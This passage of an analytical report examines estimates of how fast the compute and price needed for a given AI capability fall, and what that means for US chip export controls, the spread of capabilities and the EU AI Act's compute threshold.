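| Mock AIME (mathematics) | All | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 8.2-fold |
| Mock AIME (mathematics) | Open-weight | 4.7-fold | 1.9 to 11.3 | 3.3-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | All | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 | 3.3-fold |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise the raw falls as 5- to 10-fold a year. The programming result is based on 13 observations and is consistent with no fall.

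Looking at open-weight models separately should limit the effect of profit margins on the price trend. Anyone with suitable chips can sell access to such a model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. A closed model's developer can cut its price simply by accepting less profit. On the mathematics test, the open-weight price fell less than half as fast as the price across all models, though the uncertainty intervals overlap widely.

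They then divided by the yearly improvement in hardware. The Epoch AI analysis they used, "Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year", implies dividing by 1.3, but in their tables they treat this as a 30% fall in cost and divide by about 1.43. Dividing by 1.3 would leave open-weight gains of 3.5-fold and 3.6-fold instead of 3.2-fold and 3.3-fold. The difference is small compared with the other uncertainties, and "around threefold" is still a fair description.

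Gundlach and colleagues attribute the remainder to algorithmic progress in a broad sense, which includes better data, distillation, faster serving software, and the extra training that makes small models good. Some of these reduce the number of operations, while others reduce only the cost of performing them.

The threefold figure depends much more on which models they kept. Without the rule that drops dominated models, the open-weight gain after removing the effect of hardware is 1.9-fold on mathematics and 0.85-fold on science, so reaching a given science score became slightly more expensive. They suggest that developers of the dropped models had other goals, such as speed. That is reasonable, and a buyer who wants the cheapest adequate model should care about the best offers. But the rule also makes a decline in price easier to find, because the best offer so far would tend to improve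 as more models came out, even if new models were no cheaper on average.

The rate also varies with the score. The price fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of science scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. Epoch AI's much higher figures cover an earlier period and fewer models per benchmark, which Gundlach and colleagues think explains part of the gap.

While the price of a fixed score fell, the cost of running the record-holding model rose 3- to 18-fold a year. In late 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at high effort on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of a run constant, progress was about half as fast on the science test and less than a fifth slower on mathematics and programming.

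Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, combine the threefold gain with hardware that improves 1.5-fold a year. They conclude that the compute cost of a fixed workload falls at least fourfold a year, so a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. This projection extends to six years a rate that Gundlach and colleagues measured over 19 months.

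### A price index for capability

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built an index like those that statistical agencies use for computers. He combined 4,605 benchmark scores into a single capability scale and fitted

log(price) = constant + β × capability + month effect

to posted token prices. The month effects show how the price of the same capability changed. From January 2025 to July 2026, it fell about 40% a year, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. That is only a 1.7-fold yearly saving, and the whole decline took place in 2025. Other ways of handling errors and suspect benchmarks give falls between 29% and 59% a year.

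The rate is low partly because the index values capability at its market price. At a given date, a model one standard deviation more capable than another typically cost only about 75% more, so a large rise in capability counts as a modest fall in price. The other price studies track the cheapest way to reach a given score. This difference in method doesn't explain the whole gap, because when Zhu tracked the cheapest models above two levels of capability, their prices still fell only 1.6-fold and 2.3-fold a year. His data also start later, and the decline may have slowed by then.

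The first version of the paper, from August 2026, included a result for the price per completed task, which Zhu withdrew in the November revision. The revised estimates range from a 38% yearly fall to a 120% yearly rise, depending on the method and the months covered, and the interval around each estimate includes zero change. The main weakness is that Zhu had token counts from only a single measurement in July or August 2026 and had to apply them to all earlier months.

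Zhu also reports a much faster estimated decline from *The plunging price of thought* (2026), in which Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI found that the cost of reaching a given level of performance had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. They used the cheapest combination of model, reasoning setting and token budget. Zhu's task prices cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the record in Emberson and Roodman's data, so his results can't confirm or contradict theirs.

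| Estimate | Yearly price fall | Accounts for tokens per task? | Causes left mixed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, price per token | 9- to 900-fold | No | Methods, data, hardware, profit margins |
| Gundlach and colleagues, all models | 5- to 10-fold | Yes | Methods, data, hardware, profit margins |
| Gundlach and colleagues, open-weight models without hardware gains | about 3-fold | Yes | Methods, data, distillation, serving software |
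| Emberson and Roodman | about 13-fold | Yes | Methods, data, hardware, profit margins |
| Zhu, price per token | 1.7-fold | No | Methods, data, hardware, profit margins |
| Zhu, price per task | unclear | Only with 2026 token counts | Methods, data, hardware, profit margins |

### Similar rates, different processes

The threefold yearly gain in inference is close to the threefold gain in pretraining from the language-model regression. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has guessed that progress is now about fourfold a year. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes notes that these three figures correspond to halving times of about 7.5, 8 and 6 months. He argues that they agree by coincidence, because each describes something different.

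Byrnes follows the LSTM study in attributing most of the gain estimated by the regression to scaling up old inventions, chiefly the transformer. He suspects that Amodei's figure counts some gains twice because it includes the work of keeping a growing number of chips busy. If buying more chips cuts the share of capacity in use from 60% to 40% and engineers then restore it to 60%, the company might record a 1.5-fold efficiency gain on top of the growth in compute.

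Byrnes also finds Amodei's figure implausibly high, because fourfold a year for seven years would compound to about 16,000-fold. He thinks Amodei must mean at least 3,000-fold even if progress used to be slower. That seems too high a minimum, because Amodei gave fourfold as the current rate and cited 1.68-fold from a 2020 paper. If the rate had risen smoothly from 1.68-fold to fourfold, the seven-year total would be about 800-fold.

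Byrnes thinks distillation is the main cause of falling inference prices. As the largest models improve, so do the small models distilled from them, which then reach scores that once required a large model. The price of reaching those scores falls even if nobody improves the architecture or the training algorithm. If he is right, the decline depends on continued progress in large models, and prices would gradually stop falling once the small models had caught up.

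Zhu's data offer some support. The posted prices of models already on sale fell only about 7% a year, so almost all the improvement came with new models. Small models account for much of that improvement. GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini contributed about 43% and 21% of the largest monthly fall, and GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4.1 mini contributed nearly all of another. If cheaper chips and better serving software were the main cause, the prices of older models should have fallen more. But sellers may leave a list price unchanged while their costs fall, as chip makers have done. The prices also don't show how OpenAI trained its small models.

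Other changes can produce the same pattern. Longer training improves small models without distillation, as the Chinchilla calculation shows. Gundlach and colleagues found that mixtures of experts offered many of the best prices among open-weight models at medium and high scores, which suggests that architecture also matters, though those models tend to be newer too. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes. Byrnes, who says he is not an expert on training language models, is right that equal rates don't imply the same causes, but his claim about distillation remains a plausible guess.

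Tadepalli takes the opposite view of the similar rates and treats them as a sign that the measurements agree. He wants to know how plausible a software intelligence explosion is. That depends on inference efficiency, because it determines how many AI researchers a fixed supply of chips can run. Since the direct evidence is thin, he averages four estimates on a logarithmic scale:

| Estimate | Yearly gain | Weight |
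|---|---|---|
| Inference prices of open-weight models on GPQA Diamond, without hardware gains | 3.2-fold | 1/2 |
| Pretraining compute of language models | 2.7-fold | 1/6 |
| Training compute of image classifiers | 2.5-fold | 1/6 |
| Scale-invariant improvements since LSTMs | 1.09-fold | 1/6 |
| Weighted average | 2.5-fold | |

The average combines figures that measure different things. The last estimate comes from the LSTM study, which attributes most of the progress in the regression to scale-dependent gains, so the average includes both total progress and one small part of it. Tadepalli gives a range of 1.5- to 7.5-fold for the pooled rate. This range excludes the lowest of his four estimates because he averages the uncertainty within each source and ignores the differences between the sources.

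These choices matter because his conclusion is finely balanced. In his model, self-sustaining acceleration requires efficiency to grow faster than research staff, which he estimates grows about 2.4-fold a year. A second condition, on how quickly AI systems take over new research tasks, looks easier to meet. Both conditions hold in 49% of his simulations, and uncertainty about the efficiency rate affects the outcome more than uncertainty about all the other inputs combined. If he had used the open-weight science figure from all models, including the dominated ones, his pooled rate would have been about 1.3-fold a year.

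## What efficiency gains mean for chip export controls

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Critics often object that the restrictions can't work because Chinese developers will find ways to build the same models with less compute. The strength of this objection depends on whether the US government wants to deny China some capability altogether, delay that capability, or limit how widely China can use it.

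The government's stated reasons don't make clear which of these it wants. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, covers computing power for both training and running advanced models. It lists weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation among the dangers.

### Denial, delay and deployment

Suppose a capability takes R times as much training compute as a restricted developer can get. If the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year and the developer's supply stays constant, the developer can reach the capability after

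ln R / ln g years

No finite shortage lasts forever while methods keep improving, so the objection is right about permanent denial. But a shortage can still cause a long delay. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, estimate that US rules left a 23.6-fold gap in speed between the chips that controlled countries could buy and the best ones available elsewhere. A later policy change reduced the gap to 3.54-fold. If both sides had equal numbers of chips, gaps of this size would cause the following delays:

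| Shortage of compute | Need falls 1.9-fold a year | Need falls 3-fold a year | Need falls 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.54-fold | 24 months | 14 months | 7 months |
| 10-fold | 43 months | 25 months | 12 months |
| 23.6-fold | 59 months | 35 months | 16 months |

The 1.9-fold rate corresponds to Forethought's estimate that efficiency doubles every 13 months for developers whose compute doesn't grow. That estimate comes from very small training runs, so the first column is only a rough guide. But a developer restricted by export controls is closer to having fixed compute than to the situation behind the usual threefold rate. The tenfold rate is Ho's best guess for all training compute, and it partly reflects gains from data that larger models helped to produce.

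A developer's compute shortage can be larger or smaller than the performance gap between individual chips. Developers can make up for slower chips by using more of them, though this takes more electricity and more connections between chips. Limits on volume make the shortage larger. Under a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, a seller can ship at most half as much of a product to China and Macau as it ships to customers in the United States. According to an article in Hindustan Times, China has also in effect blocked imports of Nvidia's H200, which the United States approved for sale there, to encourage companies to buy domestic chips.

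Efficiency does less to defeat controls that aim to limit deployment. Suppose a task takes 10^16 FLOP and a chip completes 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second. Then 10,000 such chips can do about 26 million tasks a day. A threefold gain in inference efficiency raises that to 78 million, which benefits the restricted country. But a rival with ten times the chips and the same software can still do ten times as many tasks. If developers use the saving to let models reason for longer, the number of tasks may not rise at all.

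### Inventing methods with little compute

Controls could also slow the efficiency gains themselves, because researchers need compute to test ideas. Sanderson and colleagues think language models would still improve if compute stayed at its current level, because some methods, such as rotary embeddings, already help in small models. They call hardware controls "no silver bullet" and want governments to monitor algorithmic research as well, and perhaps guide it.

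They expect restrictions to slow progress but not stop it. In their review of past techniques, the largest gains came from methods that work best with a lot of compute. A developer limited to the other methods would still improve, but would miss many of the gains behind the most capable models. If compute stopped growing, they expect researchers to look harder for methods that work at small scale and for ways to reduce the compute that the other methods need.

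*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines how much compute researchers used to develop new methods. Barnett, who like Scher works at MIRI, listed 36 pretraining innovations in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 or in the earlier models their developers built on. For each innovation, he added up the compute for all the experiments reported in the original paper and calculated the combined speed of the chips.

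| Innovation | Total compute (FLOP) | Combined chip speed (10^12 FLOP per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, a way to cut text into tokens | 9.0 × 10^18 | 23 |
| Transformer | 4.0 × 10^19 | 85 |
| RMSNorm | 1.4 × 10^20 | 149 |
| FlashAttention | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2,540 |
| ZeRO, a way to spread training over many chips | negligible | 50,000 |

An innovation can take little total compute to develop but still need high combined chip speed. ZeRO could be tested without training a model to the end, because it gives the same mathematical result as ordinary training, but showing that it worked required many chips at once. A quarter of the innovations used negligible total compute.

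Barnett then asked how many of the 36 would have been possible under various compute limits. A cap at the compute used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out about half, as would a cap of eight H100 chips. He concludes that export controls probably won't slow algorithmic progress in rival countries much, because their existing hardware is enough for this kind of research.

The transformer shows why this conclusion is plausible. A method can take little compute to invent even if its largest benefits appear only in very large models. All the experiments in the original transformer paper used 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which a single H100 running at 40% of its top speed could do in a little over a day. Yet the LSTM study attributes most of the progress up to 2023 to the transformer.

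Other parts of Barnett's evidence are less reassuring for a developer under export controls. He counted only experiments in the papers that introduced successful methods, so his totals omit failed ideas, earlier research on which a method built, and later tests in larger models. A research group needs compute for all of these, since it can't know in advance which ideas will succeed. On the other hand, he points out that researchers with less compute would probably use it more economically, so his totals overstate what the experiments required. The count also gives every innovation equal weight, so half of the innovations could have produced much more or much less than half of the efficiency gain.

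The compute used to develop new methods is also rising. Among innovations that used more than a negligible amount, total compute grew 2.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval of 1.9 to 3.4. The combined speed of the chips used grew 2.1-fold a year. If these trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will use the equivalent of about 1,000 H100s and, where total compute isn't negligible, about 10^24 FLOP. Barnett thinks limits at that level might slow algorithmic progress, although they are 10 to 100 times lower than what developers used to train the leading models of 2025.

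### When the rival has more chips

A better method also helps a rival with more compute. Suppose capability is log10 C, and a restricted developer has 10^24 FLOP for a training run while its rival has 10^25, so their capabilities are 24 and 25. If both adopt method A from the earlier example, both gain one unit and the gap stays the same. If both adopt method B, whose benefit grows with compute, their capabilities become 25.8 and 27, and the gap grows from 1 to 1.2.

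If most efficiency gains resemble method B, as the LSTM study suggests, export controls become more effective as methods improve. Mertens and colleagues analyzed 809 models and attributed most of the best models' performance to training compute, which also suggests this, although that share depends heavily on the slope they used.

This reply depends on the rival learning about the new method. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish much about their methods, so US companies can copy them, while the leading US companies reveal less about theirs. Secrecy therefore probably makes controls more effective, since a restricted developer has to use some of its scarce compute to rediscover what its rivals already know.

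The reply is convincing if the aim of export controls is to stay ahead, but it does little to address worries about an absolute level of ability. A model that can help design a weapon still endangers others even if another country has a better model, so how long the controls delay such a model matters more than how large a lead they preserve.

### DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B

The case that people cite most often against export controls is DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. It matched or beat Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with about an eleventh of the chip-hours, but on a different kind of chip. The technical reports of both companies give the numbers needed to check, with the formula C = 6ND, how much of the difference was a saving in compute:

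| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 405 billion | 10.9 |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15.6 trillion | 1.05 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 11.5 |
| Chip-hours | 2.788 million (H800) | 30.84 million (H100) | 11.1 |
| FLOP per second per chip | 3.3 × 10^14 | 3.4 × 10^14 | 1.04 |

Both kinds of chip completed about the same number of operations per second, so the saving in chip-hours was almost entirely a saving in compute. The calculation also makes DeepSeek's figure for its training run, which some people doubted, more credible, because the implied speed is ordinary for these chips. Anyone can check the number of parameters in the published model, but the number of training tokens is known only from DeepSeek's own report.

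Almost all the saving comes from the number of active parameters. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts that has 671 billion parameters in total and uses about one in 18 of them for each token. Meta chose an ordinary transformer because it expected training to be more stable. The comparison therefore measures the difference between two companies' design choices rather than how far the best methods advanced in the five months between the releases.

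DeepSeek valued its training run at about $5.6 million, which is 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 per hour. DeepSeek says this excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries, the cost of owning enough chips for that work, and the compute used to train DeepSeek's own R1 series of reasoning models, whose outputs were used in post-training. The $5.6 million is a reasonable estimate of what repeating the final run would cost someone who already had the recipe, but developing the model cost much more.

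DeepSeek-V3 is also a weak test of controls, because the H800 could do this kind of arithmetic as fast as the H100. Nvidia designed the H800 for China after the first US rules in 2022. Its connections between chips were slower than the H100's, and DeepSeek's engineers had to work around that. The United States banned its export in October 2023. Sanderson and colleagues report that DeepSeek's chief executive said money had never been a problem for the company, but bans on chip shipments were.

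Unlike most commentators, Dario Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that DeepSeek-V3 came close to US models seven to ten months older, at a cost roughly in line with the usual trend. He estimated that costs fall fourfold a year, so a model should cost a third to a quarter as much as a similar one trained nine to twelve months earlier. On this reading, the 11.5-fold gap with Llama 3.1 405B looks so large because Llama was expensive for its ability.

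Amodei also argued that companies spend their savings on more capable models, because greater capability is worth so much to them. He expected AI that surpasses nearly all people at nearly everything to need millions of chips, which would be hard to smuggle. He therefore concluded that efficiency gains make export controls more important. His company, Anthropic, competes with Chinese developers and has an interest in this conclusion. But developers have kept increasing their training compute as efficiency has improved, which is consistent with his point about reinvestment. The need for millions of chips was a forecast, and DeepSeek-V3 provides no evidence for or against it.

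### Kimi K3

The debate resumed in July 2026 when Moonshot AI, a Beijing company with about 300 employees, released Kimi K3. Early assessments in The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* put the model level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 but behind the best US models. Days earlier, the research firm SemiAnalysis had written that Chinese developers had too little compute to reach the frontier.

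Moonshot told China's National Business Daily in July that K3's performance gains came from its own original changes to the architecture and denied that they came from distillation, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. But in September, Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai. OpenAI made a similar accusation against people associated with Moonshot.

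These statements don't directly contradict each other. Moonshot could have trained on the outputs of US models and also improved its architecture, and Anthropic's total covers several companies. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, thought distillation alone could not explain results as good as K3's. This is an impression, not a measurement, but it agrees with the finding that it is hard to distill a student model that is much better than its teacher. Distillation would be a more plausible explanation if K3's teachers were the stronger US models, whose performance K3 didn't match.

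Another explanation is that Moonshot had more compute than the controls were supposed to allow. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, said that Moonshot's small, talented team made up for much of its lack of compute, and that Chinese companies could easily rent chips outside China. A person with knowledge of Moonshot's operations told Reuters that the company rents its training compute and prefers overseas providers. Moonshot was therefore probably not limited to the chips it could import when it developed K3.

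K3 shows that a small Chinese company could build a strong model in 2026, but none of these statements includes its training compute, so nobody can calculate an efficiency gain from them. SemiAnalysis reports 2.8 trillion parameters, but the formula for training compute requires the number of active parameters and the number of training tokens.

K3 is better evidence about deployment. The model is too large for one of Nvidia's standard eight-chip B200 servers, so running it requires newer or larger systems. In tests by Artificial Analysis, it cost an average of $0.94 per task, close to the $1.04 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and about half the $1.80 for Claude Opus 4.8. Earlier Chinese open-weight models had been much cheaper. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, thought K3 used a lot of tokens. He also suggested that Chinese companies release their models' parameters partly because they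 lack the chips to serve customers themselves. OpenAI competes with these companies, so there is reason for some caution about his view, but there is a real risk that a developer that saves compute in training may still be unable to offer the finished model to many users.

### The rule on rented chips

Renting had become common because of how BIS wrote and explained the earlier controls. In October 2023, it barred exporting advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that BIS didn't specify whether this included chips that stayed in, for example, Malaysia while a Chinese company used them over the internet. BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its export rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*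 (2026). It now maintains that the 2023 rule always covered such remote use.

BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (May 2026) confirmed that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign branch of a company headquartered in China. But companies could still rent chips owned by others. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think-tank, estimates that remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggled chips another fifth.

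BIS released the new rule on 15 November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). In its announcement, BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

Under the rule, a company needs a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centres will provide more than a certain amount of computing power to firms with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. The Vanguard USA's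 *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that this equals about 750 H100s.

The limit covers access through intermediaries and counts together any data centres that share computing resources or workloads. It also applies to chips already installed. If a data centre later starts providing a Chinese customer with more than the permitted amount, its owner or operator needs a licence. BIS will decide applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the ones online shops use to suggest products. Separately, exporters now need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except for companies with US headquarters that meet reporting requirements.

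Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The US broadcaster VOA reported that BIS, in guidance of 1 December, gave 17 February 2027 as the deadline for some of these operators.

The threshold allows a good deal of research. It is more than 90 times the eight H100s that would have sufficed for about half of the innovations in Barnett's list. At the speed DeepSeek achieved, 750 chips could also repeat the final training run of DeepSeek-V3:

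| Training run | Compute (FLOP) | Time on 750 chips |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 5 months |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.9 years |
| A hypothetical larger run | 10^26 | 13 years |

A company that relied entirely on 750 rented chips could therefore reproduce a leading open-weight model from late 2024, but couldn't realistically complete a 10^26 FLOP training run. The threshold is fixed, so efficiency gains will weaken it. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, then two years from now 750 chips will be able to do what takes 6,750 today. BIS would have to lower the threshold repeatedly to keep the same capability out of reach. Chinese companies can also combine rented chips with their own.

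### Early effects

The clearest public statements come from large companies. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow and updates would come later. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, warned that the company's shortage of computing power could get worse over the next two years. Alibaba plans to train more of its Qwen models on chips from its own subsidiary. Both companies are believed to have large stocks of Nvidia chips, so smaller developers may face worse shortages.

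Reuters reported on 26 November that Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, was behind schedule with GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters that it had planned to release in November. One person familiar with the matter said the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot normally leaves about six months between major releases. A person with knowledge of its operations said the company expects this interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing power. The same person estimated that its next flagship model, Kimi K4, could slip to around mid-2027. These accounts come from anonymous sources and are mostly forecasts.

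Companies that build applications on existing models have felt little effect. Jia Zijian, the founder of an education technology firm, told AFP that few such companies train their own models and that those that do don't need the most powerful chips (*US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, The Straits Times). If so, the rule has so far affected development much more than deployment, though it also covers large amounts of computing power for running models.

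Enforcement has continued to tighten. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it had deployed technology to track the location of its chips, which should make smuggling harder. Congress is considering several more bills. Chinese companies may respond by renting chips in places such as Japan or Kazakhstan, and in the longer term they hope to replace US chips. The bank UBS expects domestic companies to supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. That share doesn't measure how much computing power China will have, because domestic companies could supply most of the processors even if these are too few or too slow.

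### What the delays could reveal

A sudden loss of compute is useful to researchers because it resembles an experiment. Developers normally choose how much compute to use, and according to Whitfill, this biases the regressions. When a government changes the supply, it does so for reasons unrelated to the quality of any one developer's methods. If Moonshot lost much of its compute and still released equally good models on time, better methods would look like a close substitute for compute. A long delay or a weaker model would suggest that they are not.

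The expected delay depends on how much compute a company loses. If China lost the quarter of its compute that comes from remote access, better methods would have to cut training requirements by a quarter to offset the loss. If requirements fall threefold a year, that would take about three months. Moonshot expects a longer delay because it depends much more on overseas providers than China as a whole does.

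US companies tightened their defences against distillation at about the same time. Without distillation, a developer needs more compute to match an existing model, just as the chip rule reduces the supply. Suppose a developer loses half its compute and also needs twice as much because it can no longer distil US models. Its shortage is fourfold, the same as if it had lost three-quarters of its compute but could still distil them. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, catching up would take about 15 months in either case, so the delay alone can't show how much each cause contributed.

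The rule can hardly explain most of GLM-5.5's delay up to the Reuters report. The model was already late by then, but the rule had taken effect only a week earlier, and existing data centres had until February to get licences. Some providers may have withdrawn early. One of Reuters' sources attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation. The rule could explain more of the forecast delay into 2027, because by then Chinese customers could have lost access to chips they use now.

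Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think-tank, suggested to VOA that the two restrictions affect different stages of development. He expects limits on distillation to slow post-training, and therefore smaller updates, in the near term, and limits on remote computing to mainly affect the large pretraining runs behind flagship models. Zhipu's releases don't fit this pattern well so far. The flagship was late partly because of limits on distillation, while GLM-5.4, a smaller update, came out the same week as the Reuters report. One company's schedule is too little evidence to reject Chan's explanation, especially since flagship models also go through post-training.

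GLM-5.4 also shows why release dates alone are a poor measure of how a compute shortage affects a developer. Zhipu built it on an existing model with 750 billion parameters and claims that a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion. If that is true, the company responded to its difficulties by improving a smaller model instead of waiting for a larger one. A developer short of compute can also release a weaker model on time or limit how many people can use it, and a study that counted only late releases would miss both.

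Comparing several developers would help more. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres with advanced Nvidia chips, while others train on a mix of Nvidia and domestic hardware. Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to build systems around its chips. If compute is the main constraint, then after February 2027 Moonshot should fall further behind its own schedule than Zhipu does, as long as the limits on distillation affect both equally. That is hard to verify because nobody outside the companies knows how much either relied on distillation.

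Engineers who move to Huawei's chips also have to rewrite software and make long training runs reliable on unfamiliar hardware, which takes time even if the new chips provide as many operations as the old ones. Any resulting delay would be evidence that developers depend on particular chips and software, but not much evidence of how much capability they lose when they have less compute.

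## How falling compute requirements spread capabilities

Export controls are an unusual reason for having little compute, but most universities, start-ups and governments also have far less than the leading AI companies. Falling compute requirements help all of them, but also help the leading companies, so a capability can spread widely while the same few companies stay ahead.

### Three developers with unequal budgets

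*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* divides developers into large companies that advance the frontier, companies with moderate budgets, and individuals or academic groups with very small budgets. Pilz, Heim and Brown first assume that each developer's spending stays constant, that everyone gets new methods and better chips at the same time, and that developers can use only models they train themselves.

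Suppose capability is log10 of effective compute, and the effective compute a fixed budget buys grows tenfold a year. The three developers start with 10^25, 10^23 and 10^21 FLOP, and a dangerous capability appears at level 26, or 10^26 FLOP.

| Year | Large company | Medium-sized company | Individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 23 | 21 |
| 1 | 26 | 24 | 22 |
| 3 | 28 | 26 | 24 |
| 5 | 30 | 28 | 26 |

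The large company gets the dangerous capability after one year, the medium-sized company after three and the individual after five. By then, the access effect has brought the individual to level 26 and the performance effect has taken the large company to level 30, so the large company's lead over the individual has not shrunk. If effective compute grew threefold a year, each step would take about twice as long.

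How much a lead in capability matters depends on the use. In share trading or a lawsuit, the side with the slightly better model may win most of the time, even if both models are excellent. But someone who can design a pathogen with a level-26 model remains dangerous when others have a level-30 model, unless the better model helps with defence. A better model might help in cybersecurity by finding and fixing vulnerabilities before attackers with weaker models can exploit them. Pilz, Heim and Brown warn that in biology, even a much better model may not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker one helped to design.

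A lead can also lose its value when performance on a task has a maximum. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so extra compute hardly improves them and smaller developers can catch up.

The starting assumptions are too simple, as Pilz, Heim and Brown acknowledge. Large companies have raised their spending quickly. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. In the example, higher spending would let the large company reach level 26 sooner without delaying anyone else. That gives society more time to prepare between a capability's first appearance and its spread. If the company publishes its model's parameters or a thief steals them, that time disappears, because others no longer need to train the model.

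### From 10^25 to 10^23 FLOP

If a capability first appears in a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, and the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, the requirement reaches 10^23 FLOP after ln 100 / ln g years. The three rates below are the estimate from the language-model regression, Ho's best guess for all training compute, and Scher's headline figure.

| Yearly fall | Years until 10^24 FLOP is enough | Until 10^23 | Until 10^21 |
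|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 10-fold | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 60-fold | 0.6 | 1.1 | 2.2 |

At the speed DeepSeek achieved, 100 chips would need almost ten years for a training run of 10^25 FLOP but 35 days for one of 10^23. At $2 per chip-hour, the cost would fall from about $17 million to $170,000, which many more organisations could afford.

The calculation assumes that the rate stays constant, that everyone can use the new methods, and that the rate applies to the capability in question. The last assumption is the weakest, because the rates come from text prediction and general benchmarks, and nobody has measured one for designing weapons or breaking into computer systems. The 60-fold rate is the least reliable of the three. At the 16-fold median rate from the same data, the fall to 10^23 FLOP takes 1.7 years.

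If savings grow with the size of the run, each improvement reduces the compute requirement by a smaller factor than the last. Method B in the earlier example makes the line relating capability to compute a fifth steeper, which cuts a requirement of 10^25 FLOP 46-fold. A second improvement of the same kind would apply to a smaller run, so it would cut the remaining requirement only 24-fold, and a third would cut it 14-fold. Small developers would therefore wait longer for the capability than if every improvement saved as much as the first.

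Forethought estimates that a hundredfold saving takes 3.9 years for developers whose compute grows with the trend and 7.2 years for those whose compute stays constant, since their efficiency doubles only every 13 months. The slower rate comes from training runs far smaller than 10^23 FLOP, so it may be too pessimistic for a developer with that much compute. But the faster rate is too optimistic for most small developers, because they can't increase their compute as fast as the leaders do.

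### The European Union's compute threshold

These calculations matter for laws that use training compute to decide which models need special oversight. The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce dangers such as loss of control over the model. *Article 51* presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total.

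Crossing the threshold doesn't make a model illegal, and a provider can contest the presumption by showing that the model isn't that capable. The text of the article, published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also allows the Commission to designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

Compute is an attractive trigger for regulation because it is easy to measure. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) add in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that large training runs are hard to hide because they need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. A developer can also estimate compute before training starts, when the model's abilities can't yet be tested. However, Sastry and colleagues list algorithmic progress among the limits of this approach, along with specialised models that are dangerous despite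 using little compute. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, and Pilz, Heim and Brown think similar tools could help someone develop biological weapons.

In 2023, GPT-4 became the first model to exceed 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold roughly marked the frontier. The threshold no longer corresponds to the same level of ability. In Scher's data, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scores about three times as high as GPT-4, though its training compute was well below the threshold. Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 are similarly capable but fall on opposite sides of it.

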